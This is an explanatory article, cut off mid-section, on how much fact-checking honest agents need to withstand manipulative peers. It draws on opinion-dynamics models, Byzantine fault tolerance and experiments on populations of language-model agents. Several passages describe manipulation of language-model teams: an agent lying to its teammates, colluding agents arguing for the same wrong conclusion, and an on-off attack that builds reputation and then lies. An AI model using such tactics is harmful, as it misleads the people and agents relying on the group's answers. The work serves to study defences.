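# How Much Checking Honest Agents Need to Withstand Manipulative Peers

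## What it means to check a claim, and what it means to withstand manipulators

When members of a group learn from one another, a few manipulators can spread a false claim widely because others repeat it in good faith. Members can protect themselves by checking what they hear, but checking takes time or money, so nobody checks everything. The practical question is how much checking a group needs to withstand a given number of manipulators. Several fields have studied parts of this question, each with its own vocabulary. Physicists model opinion in groups where some voters never change their minds. Computer scientists design networks to keep working when some machines send false data, and economists ask when anyone will pay to verify a rumour. The newest work uses teams of language models, the software behind chatbots.

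An honest agent tries to hold and pass on true claims, though it can be mistaken or misled. A manipulative agent spreads false claims on purpose, and z is the fraction of such agents in the population.

For example, ten agents planning a lorry route might need to know how much weight an old bridge can carry. They pool their answers. The true limit is 30 tonnes. Two of the ten are manipulative (z = 0.2) and say it is 40. Three of the eight honest agents have read the sign at the bridge, and the other five know only what their peers tell them. Any honest agent can also look up the limit in the county's engineering records for one coin.

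### Looking it up, asking around, trusting a record

An agent checks a claim directly when it tests the claim against the world, a source document, a calculation or a proof, without relying on other agents' opinions. The cost depends heavily on the kind of claim. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of misinformation written by language models, puts the cost of generating an article with two cheap models at about 0.1 cents and the cost of fact-checking it at more than 20 cents. Web searches account for roughly two-thirds of the average cost of checking. Claims that can be looked up in a well-organized register can be far cheaper to check. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which examines tools for verifying citations, rule-based programs cost a fraction of a cent per entry, while a single call to a language model costs on the order of cents. Letting the model use search tools multiplies the model's cost by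 two to five, without a proportionate improvement in results.

To defeat a direct check, a manipulator has to falsify the record or choose a claim that no record settles. It can also make claims faster than honest agents can afford to test them, which seems easier at the prices in *VEX-Bench*.

Under corroboration, which costs no coin, an agent accepts a claim because enough separate peers report it. Malkhi, Mansour and Reiter, in *On Diffusing Updates in a Byzantine Environment*, stated this rule exactly for computers that hold copies of the same data. They assume that fewer than t machines are faulty and that at least t correct machines receive each update from its source. Every other correct machine accepts the update only after t different machines have sent it. For the bridge, t = 3 works. The three agents who read the sign can supply three reports of "30", while the two liars can supply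 only two of "40". As long as honest agents pass on only what they have accepted, none of them will receive a third report of "40". The receiver must know who sent each report, since otherwise one liar could pose as three agents.

Requiring corroboration slows the spread of updates and adds message traffic. Malkhi and colleagues measure the delay as the expected number of rounds until the last correct machine accepts an update, and the traffic as the largest number of messages any machine must receive in one round. Early progress is slow because a machine that has received a true update only twice must not pass it on yet.

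A manipulator can beat this rule by getting more agents to support its claim. It can recruit accomplices. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how teams of language models combine their answers, lists an attack in which colluding agents submit different arguments for the same wrong conclusion. It can also use the honest agents themselves. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five language-model agents partial views of an object's movements and had one of them lie about where the object ended up. Honest members kept repeating the lie after the liar had left the discussion, so anyone counting reports would have counted one source several times. The bridge group's rule would fail in the same way if one of the five uninformed agents came to believe "40" for any reason and repeated it, because three agents would then be reporting it.

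The term "direct verification" can mislead here, because research on gossip protocols, in which each machine passes news to randomly chosen partners, uses it for a form of corroboration. *Scalable Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Gossip* (Pavlovič, 2009) describes a procedure in which a node accepts an update once it has gossiped with t + 1 different nodes that have already accepted it, where t is the number of malicious nodes. No node checks the update against the outside world during this procedure.

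The remaining option is to rely on a peer's track record, believing a claim because whoever made it has been right before. This saves the agent from checking the claim itself, but it requires agents to keep the same identity from task to task, and somebody must have found out how the earlier claims turned out. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses the reduction in checking to measure trust. In its game, each of four agents holds the answer to one puzzle, and the team escapes only if someone offers the full four-part password. A wrong password kills the agent that offers it. An agent can pay a coin to inspect another puzzle and solve it for itself. Chen measures how much less often a model pays to check when it remembers a teammate's reliable past than when it remembers nothing from earlier games.

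Malicious agents can exploit a reputation system by answering honestly until they have built a reputation and then lying on every later task. Zhang and colleagues call this an on-off attack. In their example, ten agents are asked for the centre of a circle. Seven give the right answer, (3, −1), and three liars with high reputations answer (3, 1). The liars lose if every vote counts equally, but they win if votes are weighted by reputation and each liar has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest agent. In the bridge example, the two liars would need more than four times the weight of each honest agent, assuming that all eight honest agents vote for 30.

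Only the direct check brings new evidence into the group. Corroboration and track records rely on evidence somebody gathered earlier, which is often a sensible way to save effort. But if none of the ten agents had read the sign, the five uninformed agents could not have learned anything true about the bridge by polling their peers.

### How often, and how well

Two quantities describe an agent's direct checking. The checking rate is the share of received claims that the agent checks. The depth of a check is the effort the agent spends on it, and more effort makes the check more likely to reveal the truth. *Debunking Rumors in Networks* (Merlino, Pin and Tabasso, 2020) models this probability as a function x of effort. The function is zero at zero effort and rises with effort, but each further unit adds less than the one before. In this model, a failed check is merely inconclusive.

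The effective checking probability, q, is the checking rate multiplied by the chance that a check succeeds. An agent that checks half the claims it receives, with an 80% chance of finding the truth each time, has q = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An agent that hastily checks every claim and succeeds 40% of the time has the same q, though its checking may well take a different amount of effort.

Suppose that each of the five uninformed agents hears "40" once and has q = 0.4. On average, two of them discover the true limit. The chance that all five miss it is 0.6^5, or about 8%. That figure assumes that their checks fail independently. If the county has lost the page for this bridge, all five checks fail, and adding more agents would not help.

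The value of q also doesn't determine what an agent believes when it has not checked or has found nothing. In Merlino and colleagues' model, the agent then adopts the view it already leaned towards, while in other models it copies whoever spoke to it. Two groups with the same q can therefore end up with different numbers of misled members.

Real checks can also flag true claims as false, which q does not capture. How much this matters depends on how common false claims are. Suppose a check catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If 20 claims in every 100 are false, it flags 16 of them along with 8 true ones, so a third of its alarms are wrong. If only 2 in 100 are false, it flags on average 1.6 of them and 9.8 true ones, so about six alarms in seven are wrong. For the same reason, *HALLMARK* recommends language models as citation checkers only where bad citations are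 common or where a person reviews the alarms afterwards.

A false alarm does more harm than wasting a coin. If one of the three agents who read the sign also looks up the bridge, misreads the entry and withdraws its report of "30", only two reports remain, and a rule that requires three will keep the other agents from accepting the truth. Raising q by making checks more suspicious can do this kind of damage even as it reduces the number of accepted lies, so false alarms need to be tracked separately. Delay also needs to be tracked. In Chen's game, one agent dies at random in any round when nobody offers a password, so a team that keeps checking forever is not safe either.

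### What the manipulators can do, and whom they meet

The harm two liars can do depends on what they are free to do. The simplest assumption comes from the voter model, a standard model of opinion in which a randomly chosen agent repeatedly copies the opinion of a random neighbour. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) adds zealots, agents who never change their opinion. Other agents are exactly as likely to copy a zealot as any other neighbour, so a zealot's only advantage is its persistence.

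Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) recount in their review of the field, *Opinion dynamics*, that "zealot" once had a looser sense, covering agents who could be talked out of a favoured opinion and later drift back to it. They also distinguish one-sided zealotry, where all the zealots hold the same opinion, from the mixed kind. The liars at the bridge are one-sided zealots if each says "40" to everyone every time. Researchers look for a tipping point for committed minorities of this sort, the size above which the whole population switches to the minority's view.

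Nothing in the model makes a zealot malicious. A sincere crank behaves in the same way.

A Byzantine agent has far more freedom than a zealot. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger, with traitors among them who "may do anything they wish". A Byzantine agent at the bridge could tell one peer "40" and another "30", stay silent towards a third, and misreport to a fourth what the others had said. If an honest agent hears "30" from one peer, and a second peer reports that the first said "40", the honest agent cannot tell from those two messages which peer is lying. The category also includes broken machines, since a designer who has prepared for any behaviour need not consider motives. A defence that holds against Byzantine agents also holds against zealots,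 but one tested only on zealots may fail when a liar tells two peers different things.

Who meets whom matters as much, and most of the formulas in this field rest on the mean-field assumption that everyone meets everyone at random. Merlino and colleagues state it as a condition on neighbourhoods: a claim is exactly as common among any one agent's peers as in the whole population. An honest agent at the bridge that consults one of the other nine at random then meets a liar with probability 2/9, and in a large population this probability is z.

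The assumption greatly simplifies the model, because a single number, the share of agents holding the false claim, can then describe the whole group. But it hides the effect of who talks to whom. If one honest agent works in an office with both liars and talks to nobody else, every report it receives is false, whatever z may be. The assumption also hides the effect of chance in small groups. Starnini and colleagues note that random fluctuations in such models shrink with the square root of the population, so a group of ten swings about thirty times as widely around the predicted share as a group of ten thousand.

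### What counts as withstanding

The tolerable fraction is the largest z for which a group still meets a stated goal. The term has no meaning without that goal, and the literature uses at least three different goals.

Computer scientists usually want a worst-case guarantee, one that holds whatever the manipulative agents do, provided there are not too many of them. It is easy to misread what such a guarantee covers. Lamport and colleagues wanted all loyal generals to settle on the same plan, and they also wanted to stop a few traitors from steering them into a bad one. They wrote that the second goal would require defining precisely what a bad plan is, which they did not attempt. Instead, they required that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, it be the order the commander sent. These conditions guarantee agreement and faithful transmission, but not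 that the order is wise.

In epidemic models, whether a false claim dies out among honest agents or persists at some level depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of further honest agents that one misled honest agent misleads. Dying out is a natural goal when manipulators plant a claim and leave, but a strange one when they stay and repeat it every day, because some honest agent can always fall for it again.

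The least strict goal allows at most a share e of honest agents, called the acceptable error, to hold the false claim. With e = 0.25, the bridge group meets this goal if at most two of its eight members are misled.

The ten agents can pass any one of these tests and fail another. Suppose they adopt a procedure in which one agent announces the limit, the rest compare notes until they are all sure they received the same announcement, and everyone then acts on it. Suppose also that the announcer is a liar and sends "40" to everyone. Every honest agent obeys the same order, and the condition about loyal commanders does not apply because the announcer is disloyal, so Lamport and colleagues' guarantee holds. Yet all eight honest agents are wrong about the bridge's limit, including the three who read the sign.

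Without the announcer, the liars could repeat "40" indefinitely while the honest agents check and correct one another, leaving one of the eight misled at any given moment. That 12.5% error is well within e, yet the claim never dies out. Alternatively, the liars could speak once, on Monday, and then stop. All five uninformed agents believe them, but by Friday the three who read the sign have corrected everyone. The claim has died out, but too late to help if the lorry crossed on Wednesday, when five of the eight still believed it.

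In a group this small, whoever sets the acceptable error e also has to say whether it applies to the average or to some required share of cases. If q = 0.4 and agents believe the liars unless a check shows them the truth, three of the eight honest agents are misled on average, which is over the limit of two. But in about 32% of cases, at least three of the five uninformed agents find the truth and the group stays within e.

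## What a committed minority can do when nobody checks

If honest agents never check claims directly (q = 0), their beliefs depend only on whom they hear and how they react. Under one common rule, any fraction of zealots, however small, eventually converts everybody, but under a similar-looking rule, zealots must make up about a tenth of the population to do so in a reasonable time.

### Copying one peer at a time

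In the voter model without zealots, one random agent copies another at each step. If a share ρ of a large group believes that the bridge can carry 40 tonnes and everyone else believes 30, the "40" camp gains a member with probability ρ(1 − ρ), when an agent who believes 30 copies one who believes 40. It loses a member with the same probability, so neither camp has an advantage, whatever its size. Only random fluctuations move the group, and according to *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* (2017), they take a time proportional to the number of agents to produce unanimity.

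Now let a fraction z of the population be zealots for "40", and let x be the share of honest agents who believe them. An honest agent who believes 30 switches if it copies a zealot or a misled honest agent, which has probability z + (1 − z)x. A misled agent switches back with probability (1 − z)(1 − x). Weighting each probability by the share of honest agents it applies to, and subtracting, gives the rate at which x changes:

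dx/dt = (1 − x)[z + (1 − z)x] − x(1 − z)(1 − x) = z(1 − x)

Copying between honest agents cancels out, because agents who are right copy misled ones exactly as often as the reverse. Only the zealots' influence remains, and it always pushes toward the wrong answer. If all honest agents start out right, the share still right after t rounds is exp(−zt), where each honest agent gets on average one chance to copy per round. With z = 0.2, half of them are misled after about 3.5 rounds. With z = 0.01, this takes about 69 rounds, and the share still right keeps falling after that. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) states the general result that in an infinite population, any finite fraction of one-sided zealots enforces consensus.

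Without a deadline, the tolerable fraction is zero for any acceptable error below 100%. A deadline raises it slightly. A large group that must act after ten rounds and accepts e = 0.25 can withstand z up to about 2.9%.

Distance from a zealot can also protect voters. In *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, Mobilia placed one zealot in an infinite grid where voters copy only their neighbours. The zealot eventually converts everyone on a line or a flat grid, but in three or more dimensions its influence fades with distance and some voters escape it.

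Honest agents who also refuse to change their minds provide more dependable protection. If a fraction s of the population holds firmly to "30", then by the same calculation the misled share of the remaining agents settles at z/(z + s). Suppose the three agents who read the sign at the bridge refuse to change their minds. With two liars, two-fifths of the other five agents are misled, or two agents on average. Mobilia and colleagues found that the swings around such an average are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of zealots, counting both sides, so even a large population can swing widely if it has only five committed members.

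### When one voice is not enough

Researchers devised the naming game to study how a population settles on a word for an object. The binary version has two words, A and B, and each agent keeps a list of one or both. At each step, a random speaker says a word from its list to a random listener, choosing at random if it has both. If the listener already has that word, both agents drop the other word if they have it. If not, the listener adds the word and the speaker's list doesn't change.

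*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) starts with every agent holding B, except for a fraction of zealots who always say A. It finds a tipping point when zealots make up 0.09789 of the population, or just under 10%. With slightly fewer zealots, a large population settles into a mixed state in which about 65% of all agents hold only B, but with slightly more, that share falls to zero.

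In any finite population, the zealots eventually win, because unanimity on A is the only state the group can never leave. Below the tipping point, the expected time to unanimity grows exponentially with the number of agents, so adding a fixed number of agents multiplies the wait. Above it, the time grows logarithmically, so doubling the population adds only a constant. The boundary is less sharp in small groups. For 100 agents with 9% zealots, Xie and colleagues calculated a distribution with two peaks, one near the mixed state and one near full conversion, so chance can move the group from the first to the second. The 10% tipping point is therefore a rough guide at best for ten agents at a bridge.

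A committed minority can harm a group without tipping it. Xie and colleagues' figures imply that at the edge of the tipping point, about 11% of the non-zealots hold only A and another 17% hold both words. If A is a lie and e = 0.25, the group meets its goal only if agents holding both words don't count as misled.

The two rules give such different results because they differ in how an honest agent responds to its first dissenter. In the voter model, hearing one dissenter can fully convert an agent. A convert surrounded by truthful agents soon copies one of them and changes back, but before that it converts one other agent on average. Its reproduction number R is therefore exactly 1, so spread among honest agents keeps the number of converts steady on average, and each conversion by a zealot adds to that number.

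In the naming game, hearing A once only makes an agent who holds B undecided. Surrounded by agents who hold B, it returns to B if it hears or says B, and it passes A on only when it speaks and happens to choose A. Returning to B is three times as likely as passing A on, so each undecided agent creates, on average, only a third of another before it reverts. A keeps dying out, and the zealots have to keep reintroducing it. Once there are enough zealots, many agents are undecided at the same time, some of them hear A again before they hear B, and each conversion makes further conversions more likely.

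The same effect appears if agents in the voter model are harder to sway. *Breaking coexistence* examines a version in which the chance of switching depends on a power of the share of agents who disagree, and finds a critical level of zealotry whenever the power exceeds 1. A power of 2 corresponds to asking two random peers and switching only if both disagree. In that case, balancing gains and losses gives a critical level of 3 − 2√2, or about 17%.

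Manipulators can lower the naming game's threshold without recruiting anyone. In *The Effects of Communication Burstiness on Consensus Formation and Tipping Points*, Doyle, Szymanski and Korniss (2018) had the committed agents speak in bursts while keeping their average rate of speech the same. This lowered the tipping point considerably, because the committed agents won over many others before those others had said much. Bursts by the uncommitted agents did not protect them to the same degree. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that the committed minority can also be smaller when the honest agents are divided among more opinions. Variation in how firmly individuals are committed raises the threshold, and *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), which includes this variation, gives a range of 10% to 40%.

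### Tests on people and language models

In 2018, Centola, Becker, Brackbill and Baronchelli tested for a tipping point in groups of people. They recruited 194 participants for a repeated online game and divided them into ten groups, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024). Each group first played until everyone used the same name for a pictured face. The experimenters then added bots that always used a different name. The share of bots ranged from 15% to 35% across the groups.

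The 25% threshold usually cited for this result is approximate. Each of the ten groups had a different minority share, so the experiment could not show how often a minority of a given size would succeed in repeated trials. In a group of 25, adding or removing one bot changes the minority's share by four percentage points.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked Q or M without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few rounds and didn't know that it belonged to a larger population. Once every agent remembered only successful rounds with one letter, the researchers introduced committed agents who always played the other.

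The result depended on which letter the committed agents had to overturn. In every model, populations that started without a convention settled on M more often than on Q, so M was the stronger convention. The table gives the number of committed agents Flint Ashery and colleagues needed to overturn a convention, and that number as a share of the population.

| Model | Population | To overturn the stronger convention | To overturn the weaker one |
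|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means the population abandoned the weaker letter by itself. Testing single agents would not have revealed this, because Llama 3.1 chose the two letters about equally often on its first move, when its memory was empty. Yet all 40 of its populations settled on M. The preference for M appeared only after agents had past matches and failures to react to.

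These thresholds also depend on how long the experiments ran. For three of the four models, a minority counted as sufficient only if it won within 30 rounds, so a smaller one might have won given more time. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates ordinary agents that follow the majority around them and committed agents that move through the network. In many configurations the committed agents always won eventually, and only the time they took varied.

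Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, covered far more cases. They recorded how likely each of four open models was to choose each word, for every possible memory of up to three rounds, and used these probabilities to calculate what large populations would do. They found the smallest committed group that could move a population from each of eight emotion words to each of the others.

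In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% was enough to move everyone from "sadness" to "joy", but the reverse took more than 63%. The same populations drifted from "trust" to "anticipation" with no committed agents, and no committed group of any size could move them directly back. Some pairs were more even, with 21% needed to go from "joy" to "anger" and 29% to return. As populations grew, the threshold rose for some pairs and fell for others before levelling off.

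A convention with a very high threshold can still be overturned. Flint and colleagues found that committed agents could sometimes reach an otherwise impossible target in two steps, by first moving the population to a third word. But fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word required a smaller total commitment than the direct route.

### Would a true answer make a group harder to tip?

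The thresholds measure social pressure alone, because none of these experiments involved a lie. Q is no more correct than M, and an agent that switches to the committed group's letter makes no mistake if its partners are switching too. Flint and colleagues note that their conventions all earn equal rewards, whereas many real alternatives do not. The theoretical work has the same limit, since Starnini and colleagues define an opinion as a subjective view, in contrast to a statement that is true whatever anyone thinks.

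A group defending a truth has evidence on its side, but it may lack a defence that the coordination games give the established convention. In those games, an agent that switches too early fails to match most of its partners and loses 50 points each time. Nobody at the bridge earns anything for agreeing with the others, so an uninformed agent there has less reason to stay with the majority than a player who earns points for matching it. A lie could therefore need fewer supporters than a new convention, and the games could overstate what an honest group can withstand.

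The existence of a right answer does not protect honest agents by itself. Swapping "30" and "40" in the voter model leaves every equation the same, because the rule does not depend on which answer is true. The county's engineering records don't help agents who never read them. The truth can raise the tipping point only if something makes honest agents more inclined to believe it than the false answer.

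The effect of such an inclination can be estimated from experiments by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They showed each language-model agent a list of what all the others supported and asked which of two opinions it wanted to support. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted almost every case. If m is the lead of the first opinion (its share of agents minus the other's), an agent chooses it with probability

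P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their built-in preference for the first opinion. An agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when m = −h. With h = 0.2, that happens when 40% of agents hold the first opinion and 60% hold the second.

De Marzo and colleagues derive the tipping point from β and h. Their z is the number of stubborn agents per regular agent, but the figures here are shares of the whole population. These figures use β = 2 as an illustration and assume that the preferred opinion is true. With no preference, stubborn agents can turn the group against the truth once they make up about 16% of the population. If agents are evenly torn when opinion is split 55 to 45 against the truth, the threshold rises to 22%, and if they are evenly torn at 60 to 40, it rises to 28%. A modest leaning towards the truth can therefore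 nearly double the share of stubborn agents the group can withstand.

If agents prefer the truth strongly enough, the group also recovers. For β = 2, they must still lean towards the truth when it is losing by about 63 to 37. De Marzo and colleagues saw both outcomes in populations of 50 regular agents running Gemma 3 27B. On a question about gender and biological sex, 35 stubborn agents tipped the group, and it stayed tipped after they left. On renewable against non-renewable energy, the group returned to its original view even after the researchers added and removed 225 stubborn agents. More than 60% of the opinion pairs they tested on this model fell in the range where a group can stay tipped.

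Raising the conformity strength β from 2 to 3 with no preference lifts the threshold from 16% to about 24%, because agents follow the existing majority more closely. But stronger conformity also makes a false consensus harder to undo. De Marzo and colleagues report that more capable models conform more strongly to the majority.

The truth might also have an advantage in conversation, for instance because an honest agent can show others a photograph of the sign. *Consensus versus persistence of disagreement in opinion formation* (Colaiori and Castellano, 2018) analyses a broad family of models in which agents hold either opinion or are undecided. In these models, an opinion can survive against zealots, however few agents hold it at first, if it tends to gain supporters when ordinary agents disagree. Suppose the truth gains 0.1 supporters on average each time two honest agents disagree about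 the bridge, and a liar shakes a truthful agent's belief in half of their meetings. The truth then survives as long as there are fewer than 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 liars per honest agent, which means liars make up less than a sixth of the population. Survival is a weak goal, however, because many honest agents may still be misled.

All of this depends on honest agents leaning towards the truth. The preferences that De Marzo and colleagues measured came from the models' training, and the agents could not look anything up. A model can just as easily lean towards a plausible falsehood. A surprising truth would then be in the same position as the weaker letter in the Llama 3.1 populations, which agents abandoned even when no committed minority opposed it.

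Private confirmation is more reliable than a leaning because it depends on the facts of the case. An agent that has looked up the bridge and will not be talked out of the answer is a steadfast witness in the voter model. If such agents and liars each make up 5% of a large population, the liars can mislead only half of the remaining honest agents in the long run, instead of all of them.

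## How the error level falls as honest agents check more

A group with no steadfast witnesses can get similar protection if all its honest members do some checking. Suppose that whenever an honest agent reconsiders a claim, it learns the truth from a direct check with probability q, and otherwise copies one randomly chosen agent, as in the voter model. This model illustrates how q, z and the error level depend on one another, and its numbers do not come from measurements of a real group.

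An honest agent ends up with the false claim only if no check shows it the truth (probability 1 − q) and the agent it copies asserts the falsehood. That agent is a manipulator with probability z, or a misled honest agent with probability (1 − z)x, where x is the misled share of honest agents. Once a large group has settled down, x stays the same from one round to the next, so

x = (1 − q)[z + (1 − z)x]

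Solving for x gives

x = (1 − q)z / (q + z − qz)

If manipulators make up a tenth of the population, about 47% of honest agents are misled at q = 0.1, about 9% at q = 0.5, and about 1% at q = 0.9. At q = 0 the formula gives 100%, which matches the usual voter model result that zealots convert everyone else.

Tracing a belief back to its origin makes the formula easier to understand. An honest agent gets its belief from a successful check (probability q), a manipulator (probability (1 − q)z) or another honest agent, who got it in one of the same three ways. Every chain of copying eventually ends at a check or a manipulator, with odds of q to (1 − q)z. For z = 0.1 and q = 0.5 the odds are ten to one, so one belief in eleven is false. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010) traces opinions back in the same way for the voter model with zealots, where the chains are random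 walks that stop at a zealot. *Asymptotic behaviour of the noisy voter model density process* (2021) treats an agent's spontaneous changes of opinion as copying from extra members of the population who never change. A successful check can likewise be treated as copying from an extra member who is always right.

Checking lowers the error by blocking manipulators' attempts and by stopping honest agents from passing errors on. At z = 0.1 and q = 0.1, manipulators directly mislead 9% of honest agents per round, and copying among honest agents multiplies that by more than five. At q = 0.5, manipulators directly mislead 5%, and the multiplier falls to 1.8. At q = 0.9, the figures are 1% and 1.1, so nearly all the remaining error comes directly from manipulators.

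### How many manipulators a given amount of checking offsets

Setting x equal to the acceptable error e and solving for z gives the tolerable fraction:

z = [q / (1 − q)] × [e / (1 − e)]

| q | Honest agents misled when z = 10% | Tolerable fraction when e = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 5.3% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 2.4% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 47% |
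| 0.95 | 0.5% | 100% |

This model has no tipping point. In the naming game, conversions made further conversions more likely, so the group converted suddenly at about 10%. Here, one report is enough to convert an agent that hasn't checked, so each misled agent adds the same amount to everyone else's risk, however many there already are. With q = 0.5, increasing the share of manipulators from 5% to 6% raises the error from 4.8% to 5.7%. The threshold of 5.3% is the share at which the error reaches the chosen limit of e = 5%, and a different limit would give a different threshold.

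The last checks raise the tolerable fraction of manipulative peers the most, because that fraction depends on the share of claims that slip through. Halving that share from 20% to 10% raises the tolerable fraction from 21% to 47%. At q = 0.95 it reaches 100%, because an agent that misses the truth 5% of the time can't be wrong more often than that, even if all its peers lie.

When the number of manipulators is fixed, though, the first checks remove the most error. At z = 0.1, raising q from 0 to 0.1 cuts the error by 53 percentage points, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the error by just over one. A group that faces few manipulators and can tolerate some error therefore gets most of the benefit from the first increases in q. A group that expects heavy infiltration has to raise q nearly to 1, and the last increases may well take the most effort because effort on a check has diminishing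 returns.

### Where the formula breaks

Agents in this model have no memory, so one that checks a fact on Monday may copy a liar on Tuesday. This assumption is reasonable if the facts keep changing and old checks go out of date, or if agents meet a claim one after another and each either checks it or copies someone who decided earlier. But if the fact is fixed and agents remember what they have found, the error shrinks towards zero.

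The model also assumes that an agent that hasn't checked relies on a single source. *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (2020) studies a rule under which agents switch only when two random peers both disagree with them. Adding checks to that rule, with q = 0.1 and z = 0.1, gives an error of about 1.4% for a group that starts out right, compared with 47% when agents copy one peer. However, this rule also brings back the sharp threshold. If more than about 52% of honest agents start out misled, the same group settles at about 85% misled, because the majority rule then reinforces the false belief. Checking half the time (q = 0.5) removes this high-error outcome.

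The error also depends heavily on whether checks fail independently of one another. Suppose the county has lost its records for one bridge in ten, while checks on the other bridges succeed often enough to keep the average q at 0.5. The error rises from 9% to nearly 17%, because the liars eventually convince everybody about the bridges without records. Differences in how often agents check don't raise the average error in this way. If half the honest agents always check and the other half never do, the checkers are never wrong and the others are wrong 18% of the time, so the average is still 9%.

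Assuming uniform mixing can overstate or understate the harm liars do. Suppose the population is split into two halves that never communicate, with all the liars in one half. At q = 0.5, 17% of the honest agents in that half are misled and none in the other, for an overall error of about 7%. The average harm is lower than the formula predicts, but the harm to honest agents in the liars' half is higher. A well-placed liar can do far more harm than the formula predicts. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) extends the tracing argument to networks of any shape. It shows that each agent's settled opinion is a weighted average of the stubborn agents' initial opinions. The weight on each stubborn agent is the chance that a random walk through the network reaches it before any other stubborn agent.

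Manipulators may also talk more than honest agents. Suppose they make up 10% of the population but honest agents hear each of them five times as often as they hear an honest peer. A copied report then comes from a manipulator with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%, which replaces z. At q = 0.5 the error rises from 9% to 26%, and honest agents would have to raise q to 0.78 to bring it back to 9%. With e = 5%, the tolerable fraction of manipulators falls from 5.3% to 1.1% at q = 0.5, and from 47% to 15% at q = 0.9. The share of manipulators in the population is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless all agents are heard about equally often.

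### Truth-seekers who listen to liars

Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, gave evidence a permanent pull on some agents, whom they called truth-seekers. An opinion in their model is a number between 0 and 1, such as an estimate of the bridge's limit on some scale. At each step, an agent averages all the opinions within a certain distance of its own, which modellers call its confidence. A truth-seeker then moves part of the way from that average to the truth:

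new opinion = a × truth + (1 − a) × average of nearby opinions

The weight a resembles q, except that the truth-seeker gets a little evidence at every step instead of all of it occasionally.

Without manipulators, very little evidence is enough. Hegselmann and Krause proved that, under rather weak conditions, the whole group agrees on the truth if every member has an arbitrarily small inclination to seek it. Similarly, in the voter model with checks, any q above zero gives no error when z = 0. Hegselmann and Krause also conjectured that truth-seekers will reach the truth even if some of their peers ignore the evidence, and *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (2014) proved it. According to *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking* (2017), truth-seekers lead some of their neighbours to the truth, but the remaining agents never reach it.

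A persistent liar removes the guarantee. Glass and Glass (2021), in *Opinion Dynamics of Social Learning with a Conflicting Source*, added a source with a fixed false opinion and the weight of r agents to a group of n ordinary ones. If all n are truth-seekers and each one's confidence range is wide enough to include everyone else, their equations put the group at a fraction (1 − a)r/(an + r) of the way from the truth to the lie. Writing q for a and z for r/(n + r) turns this into the error formula above, but here the error is a shift in every honest agent's belief. With q = 0.5 and z = 0.1, they all believe about 30.9, whereas in the voter model 9% of honest agents believe "40 tonnes" and the rest believe "30".

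Narrower confidence can abruptly restore the guarantee. In one of Glass and Glass's cases, half of 100 agents were truth-seekers with a = 0.5, the truth was at 0.75, and a source with the weight of ten agents stood at 0.25. With a confidence of 0.38, all 100 agents reached the truth. With 0.39, the agents who didn't seek the truth remained under the source's influence and settled at 0.63, which kept the truth-seekers at 0.71. But below about 0.28, the group tended to split, and some of the agents who weren't seeking the truth adopted the source's opinion. Ignoring distant opinions therefore protects a group only until the truth-seekers lose contact with agents they might have drawn to the truth.

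A stronger pull towards the truth can have the same drawback, because truth-seekers who reach it quickly may leave behind others whom slower ones would have brought along. An agent willing to check may also gain nothing if it can't follow the records. Glass and Glass tried a version without the false source in which the truth attracts only those truth-seekers whose opinions are already close to it. At low confidence, raising the share of truth-seekers from 5% to 90% then made hardly any difference.

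The manipulators' choice of lie also matters. Douven and Hegselmann (2021), in *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model*, exposed 50 truth-seekers to between 1 and 50 campaigners with a fixed false opinion. With the truth at 0.1 and a = 0.5, campaigners drew truth-seekers away most effectively when their lie was close to the truth, at 0.3 rather than 0.5 or 0.7. But they converted nobody until the lie was very close to the truth (0.11, for instance) and a was down to about 0.05. It is therefore much easier for manipulators to make people doubt the truth than to make them believe something else.

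Douven and Hegselmann also added free riders, who average their peers' opinions and never look at the evidence. Ten free riders did almost as much damage as fifty. This happened because, when confidence was wide enough, campaigners too far from the truth-seekers to influence them directly still pulled on the free riders, who in turn pulled on the truth-seekers. The apparent conflict with the voter model, where only the average amount of checking counts, comes from Douven and Hegselmann's strict measure of error. They counted a truth-seeker as right only if it ended within 0.001 of the truth, although a small error may hardly matter in practice, as when a lorry driver is given a weight limit that is off by a few kilograms. Under this measure, a small but lasting pull was enough to make all 50 truth-seekers fail at once.

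### Stubborn agents in networks of language models

Friedkin and Johnsen's model, from 1990, anchors each agent to its own first belief instead of the truth:

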